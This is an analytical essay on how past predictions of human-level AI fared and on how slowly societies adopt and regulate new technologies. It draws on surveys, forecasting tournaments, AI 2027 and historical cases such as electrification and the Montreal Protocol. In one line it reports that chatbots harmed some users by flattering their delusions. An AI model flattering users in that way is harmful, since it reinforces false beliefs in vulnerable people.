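Since the 1950s, people have published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The famous early forecasts predicted too much too soon. Forecasts from the past few years mostly underestimated progress, at least in what AI systems would be able to do.

### Dates that have passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. They were nowhere near it in 1985, and in late 2026 the best AI still does worse than paid freelancers on most remote projects. Turing made a more specific forecast about his test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. According to *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), he predicted in 1950 that machines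 would pass it 30% of the time by 2000. No program managed that in 2000.

Good's and Vinge's forecasts are harder to score. Good's "more probable than not" for the twentieth century could mean 51%, and one miss at those odds is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but his wider range extends to 2030.

The forecasts people remember, such as Simon's, are a biased sample. His confidence was not typical of his profession, at least by the 1970s. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with the intelligence of an adult. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the results: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. It labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are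 probably numbers of people. Either way, about 70% of the answers were fifty years or more. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

### Ninety-five predictions

To look beyond famous examples, Armstrong and Sotala started with 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey, so a poll of dozens of people counted the same as one journalist's guess.

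Experts made 62 of the 95 predictions, and they often disagreed by fifty years or more, which means many of their predictions must be badly wrong whenever AI arrives. They most often predicted that AI was about twenty years away. 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, 20% would have fallen in that window. A date twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it makes the work seem important but is unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

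A harsher theory, the Maes–Garreau law, holds that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Their predicted dates were close to their own seventieth birthdays. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The law therefore failed in the strict form they tested, but forecasters may still prefer dates within their own lifetimes without choosing the last few years.

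Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their predicted dates also clustered around twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that newer forecasts shared the same faults. I find this less convincing than the disagreement among experts, because a list of failures will contain mostly short forecasts. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years away.

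Armstrong and Sotala offered a better explanation for the poor results. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who forecasts AGI may never find out. Armstrong and Sotala also thought insights were much harder to predict than the results of steady work. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for so long that they thought a solution was probably not close, and nobody solved it in the next fourteen years.

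### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil attached dates to enough of his predictions that they can be scored. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later decades. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports his own review of the predictions for 2009. He judged 89 of the 108 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He judged only one simply wrong, and said he had meant it as a joke.

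Other people judged Kurzweil's predictions less generously. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) recruited nine volunteers to mark the predictions in the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group marked them separately through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points. Armstrong repeated the exercise on the predictions for 2019 with 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages.

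| Predictions for | Who scored them | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% | 3% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap comes from loose wording. Kurzweil predicted that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. He counted this as correct because a few such systems existed and he had not said they would be common. He also defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common, but IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to reach about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, only by 2015.

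The scores also depend on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil counted 108 for 2009, or 147 in another tally, while Armstrong divided the text into 172. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked this as one false prediction and one true one, so a failed idea earned half marks. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score. The five predictions for 2019 that all the volunteers judged false were all part of Kurzweil's vision of convincing virtual reality.

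It is hard to say whether 30% or 42% is a bad score, because nobody seems to have scored another futurist's 1999 predictions in the same way. Many of the predictions were specific, and most specific guesses about life ten years ahead would be wrong. Still, the independent scores are far below Kurzweil's own, and the predictions for twenty years ahead did worse than those for ten.

Some readers think Kurzweil is usually right but too early. If so, more of his predictions for 2019 should come true over time. Two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, came true for a while in 2020, when the pandemic forced people to use technology they already had. Another reader noticed that his predictions about software, such as speech recognition, had done better than those about hardware and biology, which is surprising because he relies on hardware trends to make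 his forecasts.

### Surveys of researchers

People with striking views are more likely to publish predictions, a problem that surveys avoid. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when there would be an even chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer from the 170 who replied was 2040. These respondents may not be typical either, because people who attended AGI conferences were far more likely to reply than the most-cited researchers in the field.

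Sarma and colleagues' review for the research organization RAND collects later results, including those from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts.

| When asked | Who | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's experts | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2020 | Metaculus users | about 2070 | 50 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
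| Early 2026 | Metaculus users | about 2033 | 7 |

The forecasts in the last column rose to 50 years and then fell to 7, rather than staying near 20 as they would if AI were always twenty years away. The rows use different definitions, and Metaculus sets an easier target than most, but forecasts also moved sharply in both pairs of surveys that asked the same kind of people. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computing models. I give this agreement only a little weight because all these forecasters were watching the same new AI models come out.

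The wording of a question can matter more than ten years of news. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. When it asked about every occupation, the answer was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date also requires economic deployment. In fact the survey told respondents to think about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and its human authors say they had to correct several drafts that mixed up distinct concepts.)

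A poorly chosen question can also make a forecast easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. One question asked panelists to predict which scenario their fellow panelists would choose in 2030. Someone who thinks a scenario has a 60% chance may expect nearly everyone to choose it if it happens, so the answers are not probabilities of the scenarios. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

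Differing definitions also make forecasts hard to score. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and closely related ideas. Some require only the ability of a typical worker, while another requires a machine to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A forecaster who predicted "AGI by 2030" and a critic of that forecast can each later choose the definition that supports their view.

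### Almost nobody expected the mathematics

The clearest recent miss concerns the Millennium Prize problems, a target that is hard to redefine. They are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd. Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026, less than two years after the survey.

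A year before the proof, experts on the LEAP panel were more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The event happened well before 2040. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over fifteen years would mean about 6%, or one in seventeen, in the first year, because 0.94 multiplied by itself fifteen times is about 0.4. On that assumption, the median forecast made a solution likely by 2040 but unlikely so soon.

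Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd's review of the past 18 months found that forecasts were also too low on other measures, though mathematics was the most extreme case. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of any group on the panel. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in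 July.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were usually too optimistic. When they say something will happen in six months, he suggests expecting it in six to eighteen.

Todd chose the questions and scored his own forecasts, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. So it helps that the Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in a larger tournament. In 2022 the institute gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results, including those for four questions on AI progress.

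| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This supports Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters, though four questions about related abilities are not much evidence. The superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI, since the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due, including those on energy and weapons.

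The evidence on company leaders is thinner. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a web page on prominent predictions, lists four misses and one success. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The page also marks down Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025. The site picks "the loudest" predictions, so they are not a fair sample of what leaders say. But Musk's target is far enough off that his prediction will be wrong even with the extra year Todd allows.

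### What forecasters got right, and where they overshot

The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong, at least for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares that year's results with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed at the end of 2024. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

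| At the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
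| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents were close on most of the tests and overestimated progress on one. They did better on FrontierMath than Todd, who in August 2025 predicted 32% for the end of 2026, less than the respondents had already predicted for the end of 2025. Within the survey, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions likewise had almost no correlation with beliefs about the long-term risk to humanity. A good record over one to three years is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for AGI is right.

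The last two rows of the table cover AI's effects rather than its abilities. The respondents greatly underestimated how much customers would pay and overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected public concern to rise more than fourfold from its 2024 level, but it rose by less than two thirds.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This was harder to get right than it sounds, since anyone who foresaw the mathematical results might well have expected a boom or mass unemployment too. But AI spread through offices somewhat faster than most people predicted. The typical forecast was that workers would use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

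Forecasters also overestimate some technologies, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did with green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Applying a general rule such as "experts are too cautious" would have made these forecasts worse.

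### The score of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

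At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it describes for the start of 2027 would happen around the end of that year, and those for the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. At 75%, the final events would happen in about November 2028. This is a good result so far for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

The grade depends on how it is calculated, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. If they had averaged over individual predictions, the February figure would have been 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. Progress in time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, because their published graph contained an error and did not match their model. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion, but its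 valuation reached $500 billion four months late. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 13.

In February they also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. By November Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. This is the most important part of the scenario and the hardest to grade, because METR's estimate includes a guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

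AI 2027 described what its authors considered the most likely single course of events, but their median dates were later. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to automate programming in 2029, and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. In their November forecast, they returned to 2027, for an even more demanding milestone. Anyone who scores their record in a few years will need to specify which forecast counts.

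### Do trends beat judgment?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than they would have by assuming that nothing would change or by extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that these simple methods had an advantage, because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

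People have also made worse forecasts by ignoring trends in AI, even though AI changes fast. Epoch AI read the reasons respondents gave for their low forecasts on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Many had said that the test looked hard and had not extrapolated from past progress. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong and two colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from older predictions. Its main lessons include that experts are overconfident and that models outperform expert judgment.

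But extrapolating a trend can also produce a forecast that is too low. AI companies' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year. At the higher rate, it would have risen from $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 (an up-to-date figure) to $19.2 billion a year later. It actually grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

A forecaster also has to choose which trend to extrapolate. In early 2025, the choice was between the long-run rate of AI progress and the faster rate that had begun in 2024. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He also misjudged the trend's shape. A test score that doubles at a steady rate goes from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to go from 2% to 4%, but Todd had expected the later gain to be about two points, like the earlier one. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both errors.

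Trend-following therefore has the better record for predicting, a few years ahead, quantities that people already measure. That record does not cover the date of AGI, because there are no past values of AGI to extrapolate. A forecaster has to use judgment to choose a substitute measure and decide what level of it would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate programming. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% time horizon of three years. In April he cut the requirement to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, and this helped move his date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite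 one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

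## How long do societies take to adopt and regulate a new technology?

Even a correct forecast of what AI will be able to do leaves open when people will use it and when governments will regulate it. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat capability, deployment and social change as three separate events. With earlier technologies, decades often passed between capability and social change.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

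By the 1980s companies had spent heavily on computers, but productivity was growing slowly. In 1990 Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity. As History News Network summarizes his argument, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. At the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

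David argued that factories had to change before electricity could help them much. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts on several floors, and machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners began by adding electric motors that each turned a section of shafting for a group of machines, which left the building and the order of work unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order in which materials passed through them, in a light single-story building, and workers could rearrange one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that the extra output from the same capital and labor mattered more than the energy saved.

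Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. A working steam-powered factory was usually too valuable to scrap, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, American manufacturers' output per unit of labor and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades before that. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

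Electricity was only one cause of that surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before. This gave employers a reason to keep experienced workers and use them better. Ford's assembly line also spread in that decade. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electric motors, so another technology is unlikely to repeat it exactly.

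### Adoption lags in 166 countries

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to personal computers and the internet. They inferred adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, not from the first recorded use. In their model, use of a technology grows steeply soon after adoption and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep probably adopted late. For American steamships, this method gives an adoption date of 1813, 25 years after the first US steamship patent.

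The average adoption lag was 47 years, higher than the median of 35 because some lags were very long. In the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010, the average is 45. The estimates vary widely, and the method gave precise and plausible results for only about two thirds of the country-technology pairs.

Adoption lags have also become much shorter. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster if it was invented ten years later. At that rate, a 15-year lag would disappear in about 35 years, and Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot continue forever. The trend may also be slightly exaggerated because their data end in 2003, so they cannot include a lag of more than 23 years for a technology invented in 1980.

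Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* They found that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. But developing economies still used the technologies they had adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies did.

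An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn helps explain the faster adoption. It found that how quickly a country adopts a technology depends on its people's education, its type of government, its openness to trade and whether it already has the technologies that came before. AI has an unusual advantage on the last point because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use it, whereas electricity couldn't spread until power stations and wires were built.

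### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over several decades. They expect the same of AI, even if its abilities improve very fast, because each stage of adoption has its own limit on speed. New methods, such as language models, have to become products, and people have to start using them. Organizations then have to change their structure, and sometimes the law has to change too.

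Safety is one limit on how fast societies adopt a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple methods that are decades old. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so in practice that information came too late to be useful.

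The need to learn from the real world also slows adoption. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars also improve through practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. In many other jobs, the necessary knowledge exists only in employees' heads, and each organization may have to teach it to AI separately.

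Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, twice the share that had used personal computers three years after they reached the mass market. But most people used AI rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A personal computer also cost far more, so people who bought one had more reason to use it.

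Their weakest step is to conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods matters little for AI's effects, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. A company that develops AI can reorganize its own research around AI without waiting for hospitals or courts. If this made AI far more capable, a few users could have large effects before most people had adopted it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows for something like this. He says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but does not think any single lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

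### A century in a decade

A month before that essay appeared, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast nearly the opposite in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years once it can do the work of human researchers.

Their argument starts from a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

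S is total research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is set at 0.75, below 1 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

If research effort grows steadily, technology grows λ/β times as fast. Research effort now grows about 4% a year, which gives 1.25% growth in technology. To fit a century into a decade, technology would have to grow ten times as fast. Research effort would first have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, and then grow 40% a year. Over ten years that comes to

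21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

so research effort would have to almost double every year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's research effort is already growing about 25-fold a year, because effective training compute grows tenfold and the computing power for running AI systems grows 2.5-fold. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year by the time AI matches human researchers. That still multiplies research effort by about 10 million in a decade, enough for more than three centuries of progress at today's rate.

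They accept that progress also needs experiments, equipment and physical labor, which AI cannot multiply so easily. They first reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so slow fields need not hold back fast ones. A rough calculation partly supports them. If thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product, and the number of experiments never rises, thinking would have to increase about 380,000-fold to produce the 620-fold rise. 10 million is far more than that. But if some discoveries require a ten-year trial, more thinking will not produce them sooner.

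Productivity rises only when people put ideas to use, but the model, which measures technology by productivity, assumes that more research raises it at once. American factories had the ideas behind the electric motor for decades before their productivity surged. The calculation is therefore better evidence for a century of inventions in a decade than for a century of changes in how people live in the same time.

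One reply is that AI could shorten this delay. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system could plan the reorganization of a workplace, or take over a remote employee's job without any reorganization. When Epoch AI tested the systems of late 2026 on its own staff's work, it found that they could not yet do this reliably.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect institutions to speed up along with research. To illustrate the danger, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Institutions keep to their procedures even in an emergency.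 In 2020 the US drug regulator met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

Both sides believe that institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI's effects will be slow too, while MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that people will make important decisions hastily and badly. Which of them is right may depend on the application, since a new drug can't reach patients without regulators and doctors, but attackers can use a new kind of cyberattack without anyone's approval.

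### Use, revenue and jobs in 2026

Revenue looks the least normal, since it grew more than tenfold in under two years, but the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic passed in July is only about 0.1% of the world's output. Use at work has also grown, but workers were doing only 5.7% of their tasks with AI at the end of 2025.

Early adopters show what a new tool can do, and most people follow slowly, once they can see that it is useful and easy to use. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), by a scholar of technology studies who writes as How to Think About Technology, describes this pattern as so ordinary that it is "boring even". The process can differ when managers order their staff to use the tool.

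Programming is the best place to test the two forecasts, because AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopted it early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise. However, in research described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

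These numbers fit the story of the electric motor. If coding makes up a little over a third of the work behind each release, making it 2.8 times as fast will increase releases by 30%, with all else unchanged. The remaining work includes deciding what to build, testing it and finding people who want it. Software companies may have to reorganize that work before AI can raise their output much further.

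The effect on employment is also small so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it when it is the cause. Goldman also estimates that building data centers has added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend.

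One of the signs Makrehchi proposes for telling a normal technology from a break with history is whether labor markets, schools and laws adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed by it within months. By that test, the labor market of 2026 looks normal.

The figures are strong evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but only weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, because their fast decade begins when AI can replace human researchers. AI's most impressive advances in 2026 were in mathematics, which supports their prediction that research would speed up most in fields that need only reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast fits the economy so far, but it has not yet been tested in the situation where the two sides disagree most.

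### The Collingridge dilemma

Even when a technology is adopted slowly, governments often cannot use the time to prepare. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

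Collingridge's example was the car. In the 1900s a British Royal Commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. A few decades later most people knew about crashes, fumes and traffic jams, but by then they had already built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car.

AI has already produced similar surprises. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that most observers did not expect AI companions to become so popular, or chatbots to harm some users by flattering their delusions. Many people had expected AI to manipulate elections on a large scale, which had not happened by then. Legislators also struggle to foresee such changes. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out 19 months later,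 lawmakers had to add such rules before the act passed in 2024.

To keep control possible, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can change later and watching for mistakes, so that a wrong decision does less harm. This advice works poorly if the first serious mistake is irreversible, as many people fear it would be with superintelligence. It is also hard to follow when competitors gain an advantage by moving first.

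### Three cases of restraint

Governments and scientists have restrained dangerous technologies before, after delays of between two and 23 years.

The United States tested and used the first atomic bombs in 1945. A year later it proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968, when five of them had the bomb and the United States alone had roughly 30,000 warheads. The treaty left those arsenals in place, but it probably helped to limit the number of nuclear powers. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975, and today there are nine.

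Several things made the treaty possible. Both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Other countries received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament negotiations. And a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and easier for inspectors to track than knowledge. As Makrehchi points out, AI spreads far more easily once a developer releases the file containing a trained model.

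Biologists responded much faster to gene splicing. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer became the first to splice genes from one organism into bacteria that could copy them. Some scientists worried that such experiments might accidentally create dangerous microbes, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, less than two years after Cohen and Boyer's first experiments, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match safety precautions to the risk of each experiment. They also recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

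The researchers were a small community, and most depended on public grants. In 1976 the US government turned their advice into conditions for funding, so a laboratory that ignored the rules could lose its grants. Almost no one was making money from gene splicing yet. The meeting also covered only laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, on which agreement would have been much harder. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years because the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

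Industry began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s and later in spray cans. The warning came decades later, in 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these chemicals would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987, shortly before researchers confirmed that CFCs had caused the hole.

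Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as it worked on substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Its first version required countries only to halve their CFC use gradually, but governments could tighten the limits as the science improved, and they soon agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

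These delays are counted from different starting points. The nuclear and genetic delays start with the technology, while the 13 years for ozone start with a warning about the harm from CFCs. Counted from the invention of CFCs in 1928, the delay was 59 years. All of these cases also ended in an agreement, so they make restraint look more likely and faster than it usually is.

AI has some of the features that helped societies regulate earlier technologies. The most capable systems come from a few companies and need enormous data centers, which are as hard to hide as a uranium plant. But these companies already earn far more from AI than anyone earned from gene splicing in 1975. They also have no harmless substitute to sell, whereas DuPont hoped to have one for CFCs, and scientists have no single measurement of AI's danger comparable to the thickness of the ozone layer.

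### A hundredfold in two years

A delay matters more when the technology changes quickly. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the faster of METR's two estimates, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years, compared with elevenfold at the older estimate.

| Delay | Example | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Gene splicing (slightly less) | 100-fold | 11-fold |
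| 13 years | Ozone | 10 trillion-fold | 5 million-fold |
| 23 years | Nuclear weapons | about 10^23-fold | 700 billion-fold |

The last two rows are not forecasts, because the trend will surely have changed by then, and nobody can say how. If a system started with a 16-hour horizon, a 5-million-fold increase would take it to tasks that need about 40,000 years of one person's work. No current forecast describes the AI that a government would face if it took 13 years to respond.

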